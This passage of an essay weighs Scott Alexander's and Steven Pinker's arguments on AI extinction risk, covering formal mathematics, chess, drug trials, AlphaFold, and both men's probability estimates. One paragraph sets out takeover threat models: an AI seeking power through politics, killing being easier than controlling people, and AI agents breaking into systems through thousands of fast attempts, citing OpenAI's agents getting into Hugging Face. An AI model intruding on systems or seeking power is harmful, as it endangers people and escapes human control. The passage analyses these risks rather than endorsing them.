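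Mathematics is a good place to look for such a stop because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so a model can test one idea after another without waiting for anything in the outside world. Four years after the argument about trophies, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander treats this as settled. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has been unproved since 1859. Common Dreams describes that claim as unverified. If either proof turns out to be correct, the best mathematicians were not near the top of the curve.

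Chess programs passed the world champion in 1997 and kept improving. The best are now rated roughly 700 points above any human in history, though the comparison is approximate because the programs mostly play each other. With that gap, the best human would expect to score less than 2% against them.

Drug development fits Pinker's view much better, because extra intelligence helps a great deal in choosing experiments but much less in speeding them up. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they turn out not to work or to be unsafe in people. Suppose a company can run ten trials at a time and each takes eight years. At the usual rate, it gets one drug. A system that predicted failures much better might raise the success rate to one in two, and the same ten trials would then produce five drugs, but the first would still take eight years.

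Computers can sometimes answer questions that once required laboratory experiments. Working out the shape of a protein used to take months or years of experiments, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold began predicting many shapes about as accurately. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over half a century. The example supports both men's arguments. AlphaFold made its predictions without new experiments, which was easier than Pinker's argument suggests. In Pinker's favor, it relied on a great many old experiments and is about as pure a gadget as anyone has built.

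Whether diminishing returns make AI safe depends on what a dangerous system would have to do. Hanania imagined an AI working its way to power through politics, which is slow and gives many people the chance to refuse. In his response to readers, he wrote that the most important comments argued that killing people is easier than controlling them. An AI could also start with a task that resembles mathematics more than politics, such as breaking into a computer. Each attempt either works or fails, usually within seconds, and a model can try thousands of times. The returns to intelligence are probably highest in this kind of work, which is how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. A biological weapon is harder for an attacker, because making one requires laboratory work that cannot be sped up in the same way.

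### What Pinker concedes, and where Alexander's odds come from

Pinker has changed his mind about language models more than once. In the 2022 exchange, he admitted that they had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he called ChatGPT an "alien intelligence" capable of astonishing feats, but complained that it made things up. He now says he underestimated how capable the models would become and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, which relays The Decoder's account of his September letter.

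The admission about recklessness does more damage to Pinker's position. He could have misjudged the technology and still be right about the nature of intelligence. But he used to say that people should simply not build a dangerous machine, and that is reassuring only if the people in charge are careful.

Pinker takes the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and agents without adequate constraints seriously. He thinks stories of doom do nothing to reduce them, and wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, liability and human control. Alexander would agree with much of this. He too wants better safety research, but he also wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Pinker still thinks the extinction scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate.

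In a 2023 essay, Alexander put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in three, though he admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. He reasoned mostly about timing, asking whether developers would get AIs that could help solve the safety problem before they got AIs that could take over, and whether the earlier AIs would help honestly. In June 2026 he put the chance at one in five. No formula produces these numbers, and Pinker, in a phrase that Robbins quotes, calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". He has a point, but calling the risk "preposterous" is also an estimate, and a more confident one than Alexander's.

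The argument over whether intelligence is one quantity explains little of the disagreement between Alexander and Pinker. If Alexander reached his 20% estimate by assuming that AI will become better than people at nearly everything, and Pinker persuaded him there was only an even chance of this, the estimate would fall to 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range. To bring it down to a level he would accept, Pinker would also have to convince Alexander that such a system would probably have harmless goals, or that people would stop it in time if it didn't.
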